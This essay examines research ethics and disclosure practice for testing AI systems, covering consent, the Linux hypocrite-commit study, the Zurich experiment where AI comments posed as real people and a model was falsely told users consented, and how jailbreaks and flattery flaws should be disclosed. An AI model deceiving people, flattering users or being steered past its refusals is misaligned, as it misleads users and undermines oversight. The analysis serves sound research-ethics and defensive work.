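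Researchers who plan to test somebody else's system can ask for permission. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents and ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The university's disclosure policy protected good-faith testers and banned excessively disruptive actions. The professionals consented to having their screens recorded. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times and could end a session, while the university's IT staff monitored the network.

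No agent left the agreed scope. The safeguards may partly explain this, but the models and tasks differed from AISI's, so the results aren't directly comparable. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can affect uninvolved users. The university could authorise attacks on its network, but it could hardly obtain consent from everyone whose work depended on it. Close monitoring and a ban on disruptive tests are a reasonable substitute for individual consent here.

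Warning people in advance can spoil a test of whether they notice something suspicious. A project's leaders can instead agree to a test at an unannounced time, which might prevent a dispute like the one in 2021 between University of Minnesota researchers and the Linux kernel's maintainers.

### Communities whose posts researchers collect

People who trade jailbreaks online are also subjects of other people's research. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, from 803 user accounts. The sources included three Reddit forums, several websites and six Discord servers. A third of the jailbreaks (469) came from the Discord servers.

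Shen and colleagues say their review board did not regard the study as research on human subjects, because it used only publicly available data and involved no interaction with participants. They promised to report results in aggregate and not to try to identify anyone. They reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, one of which had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted the paper.

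The researchers' claim that the data were public is stronger for Reddit than for Discord. The paper describes Discord as a private platform where people need an invite link to enter a server, and it lists the six servers as accessible by invitation. The researchers had found them through a public directory, so joining was easy. Still, someone who posts in a chat room with a few regulars may not expect a researcher to copy every post in the channel.

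The possible harm to individuals is mostly indirect. Someone who posted a jailbreak could lose an account if a study links it to her. Aggregate reporting reduces this risk, but releasing the full text of prompts restores some of it, because readers can search for the wording. A study could also harm the group, because members may stop sharing if they discover that an outsider has been collecting their posts.

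Getting consent from the owners of all 803 accounts would have been difficult, as some accounts had probably fallen out of use. But it would have been practicable to ask the moderators of six servers, post a notice in each and let members opt out. A moderator can't consent for each member, but she can explain what the community expects. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of comments from the University of Zurich's disputed Reddit experiment, suggests that consent procedures focused on individuals may miss harm to a community, and that future guidelines may need to include community consultation.

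Researchers who criticise the usual practice have often benefited from it. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), the researchers acknowledge that they have used data from public sites and benefited from the broad consent procedures they criticise. In their interviews, they explained the project aloud and reminded people at the beginning and end that they could withdraw or have information removed. This is much easier to do with interviewees than with the people who wrote thousands of old posts. For posts, paraphrasing quotations and leaving out usernames would be a good minimum.

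### Why a developer's permission isn't enough

A developer can authorise tests of its own model and promise not to sue the tester. It can't consent to a study on behalf of the people who use the model or appear in its output, because it is not their legally authorised representative. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, consent has to come from the person or from such a representative, such as a parent for a young child.

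As a trusted testing partner, AISI could switch off the developers' cyber filters for its tests. This did not give it the open-source maintainer's permission, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken GitHub's terms of service.

Some developers' terms allow them to use customers' conversations for research. A customer who accepts such terms has probably learned very little about any particular study. Her agreement is also with the company, so an unrelated group of volunteer researchers can't rely on it. Even if she consents to their study, that doesn't give them permission to break the developer's rules. They may need both consent from participants and permission from the developer.

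### A consent and notice plan for the five volunteers

The five volunteers could have avoided most of their consent problems with a plan of about a page:

1. *Start in private.* Look for flaws on a private server with invented messages. Give every tester a consent form that covers offensive content, logs, publication and the last date for removing data.
2. *Ask the hosts.* Get written permission from the chat server's administrators and tell them that the group will attack the agent. Check the chat company's rules for automated accounts.
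3. *Let people opt in.* Move to the public server only if the private test can't answer the question. Use a separate channel for adults, turn off private messages and require members to accept the notice before the agent reads anything they write.
4. *Keep watch.* Run the agent only when a named volunteer is watching and can switch it off. If anyone finds a way to make it obey strangers, return to the private server.
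5. *Prepare for accidents.* If the agent exposes someone, stop it, remove the post and tell that person within a day. Don't send her messages to a developer without asking her.
6. *Close the study.* Post a short account of the results on the server and delete the raw logs on the promised date.

The notice could read:

> Five volunteers are testing the AI agent in this channel for security flaws until [date]. We will try to make it fail, so please don't post anything private about yourself or anyone else. We store what you write here, and the companies that provide the AI models receive it too. We may publish our results, but we won't use names or quote your messages. You must be 18 or over. Taking part is voluntary, and the agent will read your messages only if you choose "I agree". You can leave at any time. To ask a question or have your messages deleted, contact [name]. After [date], we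 can't remove them from our results.

The bystander in the invented case never saw a notice like this. The group should tell her privately which messages appeared, how long they were visible, and who may still have copies, including the developers whose models processed them. It should also offer to delete its own copies. If she doesn't reply, the group should treat that as a refusal to let it use the messages. If she agrees, her consent covers only what the volunteers do with the messages from then on.

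## Would formal ethics review make independent research safer?

An ethics board would probably have asked the five volunteers for a consent plan before their agent went online. It is less certain that boards prevent harm in practice. In two well-known cases, university researchers involved an ethics board, and the people they experimented on still objected. Only one board saw the plan in advance, and the researchers ignored most of its advice.

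### The flawed Linux patches

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on most servers and, as part of Android, on most phones. Anyone can email a proposed change, called a patch, to the maintainers, who each look after part of the code. In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu of the University of Minnesota asked whether an attacker could get a vulnerability past the maintainers by hiding it in a small, useful-looking repair. They called such patches "hypocrite commits".

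In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers tested whether Linux kernel maintainers would approve patches that introduced vulnerabilities. According to their *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, they used a program to find three places in the kernel where a vulnerability was almost complete, along with three real but minor bugs. Each patch fixed a minor bug but also completed a vulnerability. When a maintainer approved a patch, the researchers pointed out the flaw and offered a correct version. They say the flawed patches never got further than email.

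The researchers didn't consult the university's review board beforehand. According to Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*, Lu approached the board after the controversy became public, and it agreed that his type of project fell outside its remit. Wu and Lu argued in their paper that they had studied the patching process rather than individual behaviour.

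The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had by then accepted the paper. A group of security professionals and academics told the conference's chairs, in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the researchers appeared to have experimented on open-source developers, but the paper stayed in the programme.

A misunderstanding triggered the kernel developers' ban months later. In April 2021, another developer at Minnesota posted a faulty patch that came from an experimental bug-finding tool. Kernel developers wrongly suspected that the deliberate sabotage was continuing, according to destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases, asked the community to refuse all patches from the university and re-examine the old ones. On 21 April, the university's computer science department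 announced that it had learned the details of the research that day and had suspended it (University of Minnesota, *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research*, 2021).

Three days later the researchers apologised in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021). They admitted that they hadn't asked the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have watched for the patches. They withdrew the paper before the conference. Kroah-Hartman told Times Higher Education that, as someone "researched on", he was unhappy to learn of the study only afterwards.

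The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which kernel developers elect, reviewed the affair. It found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. The harm was mostly lost time and trust. Developers had to re-examine 435 earlier contributions from the university, most of which were sound. The experiment was only partly to blame for this work, since the kernel developers had chosen to distrust the whole university.

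Afterwards, the Linux Foundation wanted the University of Minnesota's ethics review board to make sure that people consent to future experiments on them, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. According to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the foundation's technical advisory board recommended that patches be reviewed internally before submission and that the advisory board and researchers write a guide to good practice together. The kernel project published such a guide in 2022, which lets researchers study public code and discussions freely but requires developers' explicit agreement to any experiment on their behaviour. The IEEE conference set up its research ethics committee the same year.

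### The persuasion experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI models to write replies and posted them as if they came from people. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. According to Ho (2025) in *The Washington Post*, the researchers tried 34 accounts, but Reddit hid the posts of 21, leaving 13 active.

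In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their anonymous draft, the researchers describe three kinds of reply:

- A *generic* reply used only the text of the original post.
- A *personalised* reply also used the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments.
- A *community-aligned* reply came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

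For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies and a model picked the most promising. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content.

The deception went beyond leaving out that an AI had written the comments. *META*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists comments in which the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent, probably to stop it from refusing. The instruction, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy.

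According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the faculty's ethics committee received an application in April 2024 for four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. Only one involved AI bots, and the committee called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's recommendations are not legally binding.

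The researchers nevertheless wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study. They may have mistaken a non-binding opinion for approval, but most readers would assume that an approved study had met the committee's conditions. The moderators also say that the committee had considered a plan to use arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

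The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them as part of a planned disclosure. The moderators filed a complaint with the university, asking for a public apology, an internal review, a requirement that researchers get moderators' permission in future, and advice against publication. The committee's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that the committee had no legal authority to prevent publication. The university thought that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project's insights were important and its risks minimal.

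Within days of the moderators' public announcement on 26 April, Reddit's chief legal officer said the company was preparing formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. They had first defended breaking the rules by citing the topic's importance, but they then apologised and promised to stop using the data.

The university then distanced itself from the study, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. It said the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students were involved while it ran. The canton's data protection commissioner couldn't tell whether to investigate the university or individuals.

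If the university's account is right, the best-known failure of ethics review in AI research was nearly an independent study. That account is hard to reconcile with the formal warning, since a university has little authority over someone who no longer works there. The moderators had received official university documents, so they had good reason to think an institution was responsible.

### Why review failed

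In the Minnesota case, the review board heard about the experiment only after it had ended, too late to stop it. Wu and Lu interacted with the maintainers, but under the Common Rule the maintainers were human subjects only if the research gathered information about them. A board could reasonably decide that the information was about a procedure, but it could also decide that a maintainer's failure to spot a planted flaw is information about the maintainer.

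In either case, the federal definition does not cover the developers' main complaint that strangers had used their time and trust without asking. The Menlo Report's test of "human-harming potential", then eight years old, would have covered it. A lack of expertise may have made things worse, because board members who have never submitted a patch depend on the researchers to explain how a patch affects the person reviewing it. The board's decision alone doesn't show whether this happened.

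The Zurich committee, on the other hand, recognised that the study was difficult and gave good advice. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, so complying fully with its rules would have ruled out the experiment as the researchers ran it, but the committee had no power to insist. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, made this point on Community Signal, a podcast for people who run online communities. He thought the researchers meant well and had been open with the moderators afterwards, but he also thought somebody should have had the power to stop them. A US board reviewing a study under the Common Rule would have had that power.

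More power might not have been enough, because the university still thought the risks were minimal after the experiment. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, argues in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that deceiving people in online communities without their consent is not low risk. The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that participants need to know about risks even when they are low. MacGregor thinks the researchers considered whether a comment might traumatise an individual but overlooked the effect on a community whose members expect to be talking to people.

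The benefits were also less certain than the university suggested. The researchers reported that 9 to 18 percent of the AI comments they analysed earned a delta, compared with about 3 percent of human comments. But they left out posts that were later deleted, so their analysis covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts. They also wrote that users never raised concerns about AI, but MacGregor had recognised one of the accounts as a bot before he became a moderator and didn't report it.

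The committee promised to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments. By September 2025, its published guidance had changed less than it had promised. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025) still allows group applications that cover several studies for up to four years, even if the researchers haven't settled every detail. They must reapply only if a change turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes", which they are responsible for checking themselves. The guidance does not mention consulting online communities, though the checklist or the committee's practice may require it.

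These cases can't show how often review works, because they became famous for going wrong, and there is no scandal when a board talks a researcher out of a bad idea. Better evidence is scarce. In *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, Abbott and Grady (2011) found many studies of how US boards operate and how much their decisions vary, but concluded that research had yet to establish whether boards protect participants effectively.

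### The case for extending review to independents

People affected by an experiment suffer the same harm whether or not the researcher has a university post. A reader commenting on LWN's article about the Linux affair noted that a private individual could equally have sent the broken patches. He found it odd that people outside academia accused the researchers of breaking an academic code. But if a maintainer's time and trust deserve protection from academic researchers, they deserve the same protection from independent ones.

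Researchers have a conflict of interest when they judge their own experiments, because they want the results. The Zurich researchers reviewed every comment, yet they let through a first-person account by an invented survivor of statutory rape. Someone with no stake in the study would have been more likely to object. But that person doesn't have to sit on a formal board, and boards have conflicts of their own. Commercial boards earn fees from the researchers whose work they review. In an undercover test described in 2009, the US Government Accountability Office sent a fictitious study of a surgical gel to three commercial boards. Two rejected it and one approved it. Volunteer researchers need an outside reviewer, but a formal board isn't always more careful than an informal reviewer.

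Many volunteers have no training in research on people. They may not know that a participant can withdraw, or they may keep private messages on a shared drive for years. Filling in a board's application form would at least make them think about these things. But the Minnesota and Zurich researchers were professionals, and ignorance wasn't their main problem. The Minnesota researchers knew why they weren't asking for permission, and the Zurich researchers had the committee's advice in writing. A board can correct an honest oversight much more easily than it can restrain people who have decided that their question justifies breaking the rules.

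The hardest problem for independent researchers to solve is that people affected by their work have no one outside the group to complain to. The Reddit moderators could write to a committee, cite an approval number and expect an answer, but the bystander in the invented case can complain only to the five people who exposed her messages. The Zurich complaint achieved little until the press and Reddit's lawyers became involved, though it did lead to an investigation and a warning. A volunteer group could offer something similar by naming an outside contact who can order it to stop the test and delete data.

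### The case against

Delay is the most common complaint about review, and it can be serious. The Zurich committee meets about every two months and wants applications two weeks before each meeting, so a researcher who just misses the deadline waits about ten weeks for a decision. In that time a developer may replace the model, or criminals may find the same flaw. But most tests for flaws don't need to involve strangers, and the volunteers can run those on a private machine while they wait. Boards could also approve a standard type of test in advance. That approval would need tighter limits than Zurich's group applications, such as a fixed list of systems and a requirement to report any change.

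The objections about cost and exclusion are harder to answer. The Zurich committee considers an application only if at least one applicant belongs to the faculty, and a commercial board's fee is high for a hobbyist. If every conference and developer required board approval, some careful volunteers would give up, and others would publish anonymously without disclosing their methods. Sponsors could pay the fees, but a developer that pays for reviews could also influence which tests go ahead. It would be fairer to require outside review only for studies that expose people who haven't agreed to take part. Even then, some volunteers would have to drop studies because they couldn't afford a board or find a partner.

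Critics also argue that boards protect institutions more than participants. Zurich's response supports this, since the university first defended publication and then denied responsibility for the project. Minnesota's department suspended the research on the day it learned the details, so an institution's concern for its reputation can also help the people affected. In both cases, though, this concern had the most effect after the scandal broke. A volunteer group has less reputation to protect, so it may stop sooner or not at all.

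Finally, ethics review may work poorly for adversarial research. Defenders behave differently when they know about a test, which is why the Minnesota researchers did not ask for consent. They could have asked the kernel project's leaders without telling anyone else the date, as penetration testers do. The same approach would have failed on Reddit, where the moderators say they would have refused.

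If a community refuses, the researchers have to give up the experiment or change it. The moderators point out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented. This is an imperfect substitute because, as the Zurich researchers argue in their draft, people who know they are being observed may respond differently from people in a real debate. They are probably right, so some questions about AI persuasion will get weaker answers if researchers respect a community's refusal. That is a real loss, but it doesn't justify experimenting on the community's members without their consent.

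### What communities have tried instead

A community's moderators or maintainers can act as its reviewers. The moderators of r/changemyview told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers, especially those who contact them beforehand, and pointed to a list of studies in which the forum had taken part. The Linux kernel's guidelines set up a similar arrangement through a written rule. Both arrangements are open to researchers without a university affiliation, and both give a say to the people who would have to deal with the consequences.

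But moderators are volunteers too. MacGregor joined the team because it had fallen behind on user reports in a forum that receives tens of thousands of comments a day. Moderators may also refuse a study because it would embarrass them, and some projects have nobody with the authority to decide. There seem to be no published figures on how many proposals these communities refuse or change, or on whether this reduces harm to members.

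More formal community panels exist in health research. *Understanding Community-Based Processes for Research Ethics Review* (Shore et al., 2011) surveyed US community groups and their partnerships with institutions, and found 109 with a review process of their own. The groups reported that the process gave them a say in which studies went ahead and made the research more relevant to them. Their main difficulty was finding the time and money. The survey is useful evidence that such panels can work, but it relies on the groups' own reports and didn't compare harm in studies with and without a panel.

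Some of these panels have legal authority. The Navajo Nation's board can refuse permission for research on its territory and reviews papers before publication. A Discord server's moderators can only remove the accounts of researchers, who may come back under other names.

Conference committees see a study only after it is over, and they can miss problems even then. Reviewers for the IEEE conference accepted the Minnesota paper even though it was about deceiving maintainers. A dedicated ethics committee should be more likely to notice such problems, and researchers who expect one to read their work may plan more carefully. The Reddit moderators made a similar argument when they asked the university to discourage publication, because they feared that a journal article would encourage others to experiment on their members. The figures available so far are mostly about paperwork. For example,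 USENIX Security rejected papers that lacked an ethics section, which shows that it could enforce the rule but doesn't show that the experiments had become safer.

Citizen science offers a model for reviewing projects earlier. Open Humans, a non-profit platform where people share personal data with research projects, lets anyone propose a project but limits it to a small number of participants until other members have reviewed it in public. A platform for testing AI agents could similarly restrict a new test to its authors' own accounts until two or three outsiders had approved the plan. The reviewers wouldn't need much authority, since the platform would enforce their decision. However, evidence is lacking that Open Humans' review process prevents harm, and an AI platform would also have to stop people from running their agents elsewhere.

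Do-it-yourself biologists faced the same lack of authority earlier. They work with living organisms at home or in shared community laboratories, mostly without an institution. In 2011, groups in Europe and North America each wrote a short code of ethics that called for safety, openness and peaceful purposes. Two years later, the network DIYbio.org started a free service where amateurs could ask biosafety professionals questions. The codes are not binding, and when several biohackers injected themselves with untested genetic treatments in front of an audience or a camera in 2017 and 2018, the rest of the community could only criticise them.

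Community laboratories can do more than publish a code of ethics, because they own the equipment. They can ask to see a project before it starts and refuse a bench to someone who won't explain it. Volunteer AI research groups also share resources, such as a server, model accounts and the money that pays for them. A group could require a second person's approval before an agent gets access to any of these. This would be a much stronger safeguard than a code of ethics on its website, though it would work only while members need the group's resources. No one has studied the codes or the laboratories' rules closely enough to know how many accidents they prevent.

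### Would a board have protected the bystander?

In the invented case, the outcome of a review would have depended largely on how the five volunteers described their project. If they had called it a software test with an agent they owned, a board might have decided that it involved no human subjects, as Minnesota's did with the patches. If they had mentioned that several hundred people could send the agent private messages and that it remembered them, almost any board would have asked why, and the bystander's family matter might never have entered the experiment.

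The approval would also have needed to cover changes to the study. Under a loose approval like the one in Zurich, the volunteers might have considered swapping in another model a minor detail. A board unfamiliar with AI agents might not have thought to require them to leave the public server once they found a serious flaw, but a panel that included an agent developer and one of the server's moderators probably would have.

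Review would not necessarily have delayed finding the flaw, because the volunteers could have kept testing privately while the board or panel considered the public part of the study.

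## Does coordinated vulnerability disclosure fit AI flaws?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the practice of telling the vendor about a flaw before publishing it, works well for flaws in the ordinary software around an AI model but much less well for flaws in the model itself. CVD grew out of experience with program code, which usually fails the same way each time and can be corrected line by line.

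### From full disclosure to 90 days

In the early 1990s, a researcher who found a security flaw in a product could tell the vendor or CERT/CC, which generally kept quiet until there was a fix. Some vendors took months or never replied. Frustrated researchers turned to Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, where they posted everything they knew about a flaw, sometimes with working attack code. Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued that criminals often knew about the flaws already and that only embarrassment made vendors act. Vendors replied that publishing attack code before a fix existed gave it to people who could never have written it themselves. In 2001 Scott Culp, who worked on security at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy".

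As a compromise, CERT/CC announced in 2000 that it would normally publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Ten years later, Microsoft proposed the name "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" to replace "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible. Two international standards describe the vendor's part. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the investigation and repair in between. Governments have since made parts of the practice compulsory. US civilian agencies, for example, must have a disclosure policy (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, 2024).

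The best-known deadline is the 90 days set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products. Since 2014 it has told vendors that it will publish a flaw after 90 days even if they have no patch. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Tech Brew describes the quarrel as a dispute over a rigid rule. Google soon allowed up to 14 extra days for a patch that was nearly ready. Since 2021 it has usually held back technical details for 30 days after a patch to give users time to install it.

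### What each step takes for granted

| Step | What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The finder tells whoever can repair the product | The product has an identifiable vendor |
| Validation | The vendor reproduces the failure and judges how serious it is | The same input produces the same failure |
| Repair | The vendor writes and tests a patch | A specific fix is possible |
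| Embargo | Finder and vendor keep the flaw from the public for an agreed period | The finder is probably alone, so silence protects users |
| Publication | The vendor publishes an advisory and users install the patch | Attackers need longer to exploit the news than users need to update |

For a long time, people who found a vulnerability could reasonably assume that nobody else had found it. In 2017 researchers at RAND, a US research institute, studied a private collection of secret vulnerabilities and estimated that outsiders would discover about 6 percent of them within a year. Other estimates were higher, but even at several times that rate, a vulnerability kept secret for 90 days would usually not have been discovered by anyone else in that time.

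### Where the process fits

In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source inference engines, which are programs that run a language model and share it among many users. To save time, these engines process several requests together and reuse stored calculations, so a mistake in keeping track of them can let one user's request interfere with another's.

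The team, led from the University of Maryland, built GRIEF, a fuzzer, which is a program that generates many varied inputs and checks for failures. Most fuzzers vary one input at a time, but GRIEF varies the timing and overlap of several individually valid requests and keeps the combinations that strain the engine.

In one experiment, a model correctly answered 87 to a school arithmetic problem, but answered 63 in all ten trials when a certain kind of request ran at the same time. Ordinary requests did not cause this error. In another experiment, a single client slowed an engine so much that only 16 of the other clients' requests received any output in 47 minutes, yet the server reported no error.

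The May 2026 preprint reports 15 vulnerabilities. The engines' developers had confirmed 10, and two had CVE identifiers, the standard catalogue numbers for publicly known vulnerabilities. In July, Brachfeld (2026) reported 16 for the university's news service, with 10 confirmed and four assigned CVE identifiers. The preprint's breakdown by type adds up to only 13, so the count of 10 confirmed flaws is more reliable than either total.

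CVD suits these flaws because both engines have maintainers who accept reports. The faults are in program code, so the maintainers can fix them without retraining a model, and the companies that run the engines can install the new version.

Reproducing the failures took more care because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. The researchers replayed each suspicious run with the randomness switched off. If the outputs differed, GRIEF compared the probabilities of the original and new tokens at the first point of difference. It treated the difference as noise if the original token was nearly as likely as the new one, while a large gap suggested a fault in the engine. The team required anomalies in the engine's stored calculations to reappear in at least two-thirds of the reruns.

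Even here, the right vendor isn't always obvious. Brachfeld reports that users tend to blame the model when the serving software corrupts an answer. They might complain to the model's developer, who can't reproduce the problem because the model is working properly.

Zhao and colleagues tested only servers they ran themselves, reported every finding to the projects and left the exact triggers out of the paper. Their work began as a class project, and the main campaigns took eight hours per engine with a small open model. Volunteers with a rented graphics processor could do something similar and follow ordinary coordinated vulnerability disclosure almost unchanged.

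### Where a model breaks the assumptions

A finder and a developer can both be honest and still disagree about whether a jailbreak works. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that a single test can't settle the question, because the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 5 percent of the time. A developer who tries it 20 times has a 36 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of never seeing it work, and would need 59 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts and successes, along with the model version, settings and dates.

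People also expect models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Its maker learns almost nothing from a report that one unwanted email got through, but an easy method for getting any email through is worth reporting. Developers may also change hosted models without telling users, so when a jailbreak stops working, the finder may not know whether the developer fixed the flaw or just replaced the model.

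Retraining a model is a less reliable fix than patching software. A programmer can often find the faulty line of code and show that changing it removes the fault. A developer who trains a model to refuse a particular jailbreak may find that a reworded version still works, or that the training has changed the model's answers to harmless questions. The flaw may also return in the next model. Developers have some faster remedies, such as filtering inputs, taking a tool away from an agent or restoring an earlier version, but these often reduce a flaw without removing it.

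A developer can't recall a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) after releasing them. Old versions of ordinary software also stay in use, but their users usually have a reason to update because the flaw endangers them. With a jailbreak of an open model, the person who would have to install the safer version may be the one who wants to misuse the old one, and in that case an embargo achieves little. An embargo is more useful for prompt injection, because companies that have built products on the open model want to protect those products and can add safeguards before the details are published.

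When a flaw transfers between models, several developers need to act at once. Software has precedents for this. In 2017 chipmakers and operating-system developers kept the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws secret for about seven months, until outsiders worked out enough to force publication a few days early. Those companies knew roughly which products shared the design, but someone who finds a flaw in a language model may have to test every other model to learn which are affected. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive reports don't share them by default, so the finder has to notify every developer herself.

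Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that developers need a process for telling each other about significant risks and their remedies. Such a process would take a burden off volunteers, though every additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Sven Cattell and colleagues proposed what was probably the first full adaptation of CVD to AI. Cattell belonged to the AI Village, the community behind the DEF CON events, and his co-authors worked at Hugging Face, which hosts open models. They objected that the CVE programme defines a vulnerability by its effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, which leaves out most reports of bias. The programme had also treated machine-learning flaws inconsistently. It gave a CVE identifier to a weakness in Proofpoint's email filter but not to a way around Cylance's malware detector, which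 received a CERT advisory.

Their alternative, coordinated flaw disclosure, compares what a model does with what its developer says it is for. It works as follows:

1. The developer publishes an extended model card, a document describing the system's purpose, its expected performance and any known problems it doesn't intend to fix within a year.
2. A finder submits sample inputs and outputs and explains how they violate the card.
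3. The developer checks the samples and accepts or rejects the report. It may reject a report because the behaviour is out of scope or because the samples are unrepresentative.
4. The finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may ask for the developer's own data and keep it confidential if necessary.
5. If the report succeeds, the system stores the samples and periodically retests the model with them.

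One of their example cards guarantees every customer with more than 100 machines that a malware detector will miss no more than 10 percent of malicious files. A single missed file doesn't show that the guarantee was broken, but a customer of that size has a valid report if its records show that the detector missed 20 percent. Both sides can argue about a specific number, which they couldn't do with a general promise of safety.

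The weakness is that developers write their own cards, so a company can limit what it has to answer for by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse card for a base model (one that others are meant to adapt) rules out many reports. They try to close this gap with a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose into scope once enough people use the model for it, even if the developer never intended that use. They don't specify how many users are enough, and developers would have a strong incentive to set the threshold high.

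The panel would be a bigger change for developers, who would lose the final say over whether a flaw exists. The AI Village's 2024 event with the OLMo model used a similar reporting process, but its panel came from the developer. An independent panel would need money, expert members, and companies willing to show it their data.

Coordinated flaw disclosure is better at establishing whether a report is valid than at deciding when to publish it. Cattell and colleagues cite a case of good cooperation in which researchers got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data, told OpenAI and waited the standard 90 days before publishing. In March 2025, Longpre and Appel announced a paper by 34 authors calling for shared standards for reporting flaws and protecting researchers.

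### Transluce's policy

Transluce, a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, goes further on timing in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, which sets different rules for security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. Transluce wrote the policy to meet AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. In its launch announcement, *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce describes the forum as a network of leading independent evaluators.

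Under requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, evaluators must publish a disclosure policy and follow it. Transluce seems to have chosen the length of its embargo itself. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, says the standard also includes disclosing conflicts of interest and keeping control of the analysis. Developers may ask evaluators to remove confidential business information, but they can't use this to hide bad results. The standard is aimed at organisations, many of which work by agreement with developers, but volunteers could publish a similar policy.

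Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree it is undesirable, criminals could soon do real harm with it, and a specific technical fix is feasible. It normally tells the developer first and, for publicly available systems, publishes within 60 days. It will wait longer by mutual agreement if the developer is making an honest effort. Transluce may also warn the developers of other systems that the flaw might affect.

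It puts most problems with a model's behaviour, including flattery and manipulation, in the other category and decides case by case whether to give notice. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the embargo, and whether secrecy would make the public safer.

Transluce may also decline to give advance notice to developers that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers, or that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor. This protects evaluators and gives companies a reason to offer legal protection. However, it puts a company's customers at risk because of the company's bad conduct if they learn of a dangerous flaw at the same time as criminals. It would be fairer to report serious security vulnerabilities through a coordinator (a body that passes reports between finders and vendors), which can shield the finder's identity.

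### A broad jailbreak and a flattering chatbot

Suppose that on 1 September testers report a jailbreak that gets a hosted chatbot to answer almost any forbidden question. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it consistently bypasses safety measures across many harmful queries. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities. Under its policy, the testers would normally publish by 31 October. A 90-day rule would give the developer until 30 November, but the other steps would be much the same.

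The classification isn't entirely consistent, because Transluce's definition requires a specific, feasible fix and a universal jailbreak may not have one. Notifying the developer still makes sense, since they can at least block the known version before attackers read about it. The definition would work better if it depended on whether the developer can substantially reduce the danger in time.

The two rules differ more if the jailbreak also works on an open model. The developer can't recall released weights, whether it has 60 days or 90. Under a strict 90-day rule, the method would still be published. Transluce makes an exception for information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, and specifically mentions open models, so its testers could report that the weakness exists and withhold the method for longer.

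Suppose the same testers hold 300 conversations with the chatbot and it praises an obviously bad business plan in 120 of them. Flattery may have no specific fix. Few criminals would profit from reading about it, and users who rely on the chatbot's advice would benefit from knowing straight away. Under Transluce's criteria, the testers could probably publish without an embargo. A 90-day rule would keep those users uninformed for three months, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

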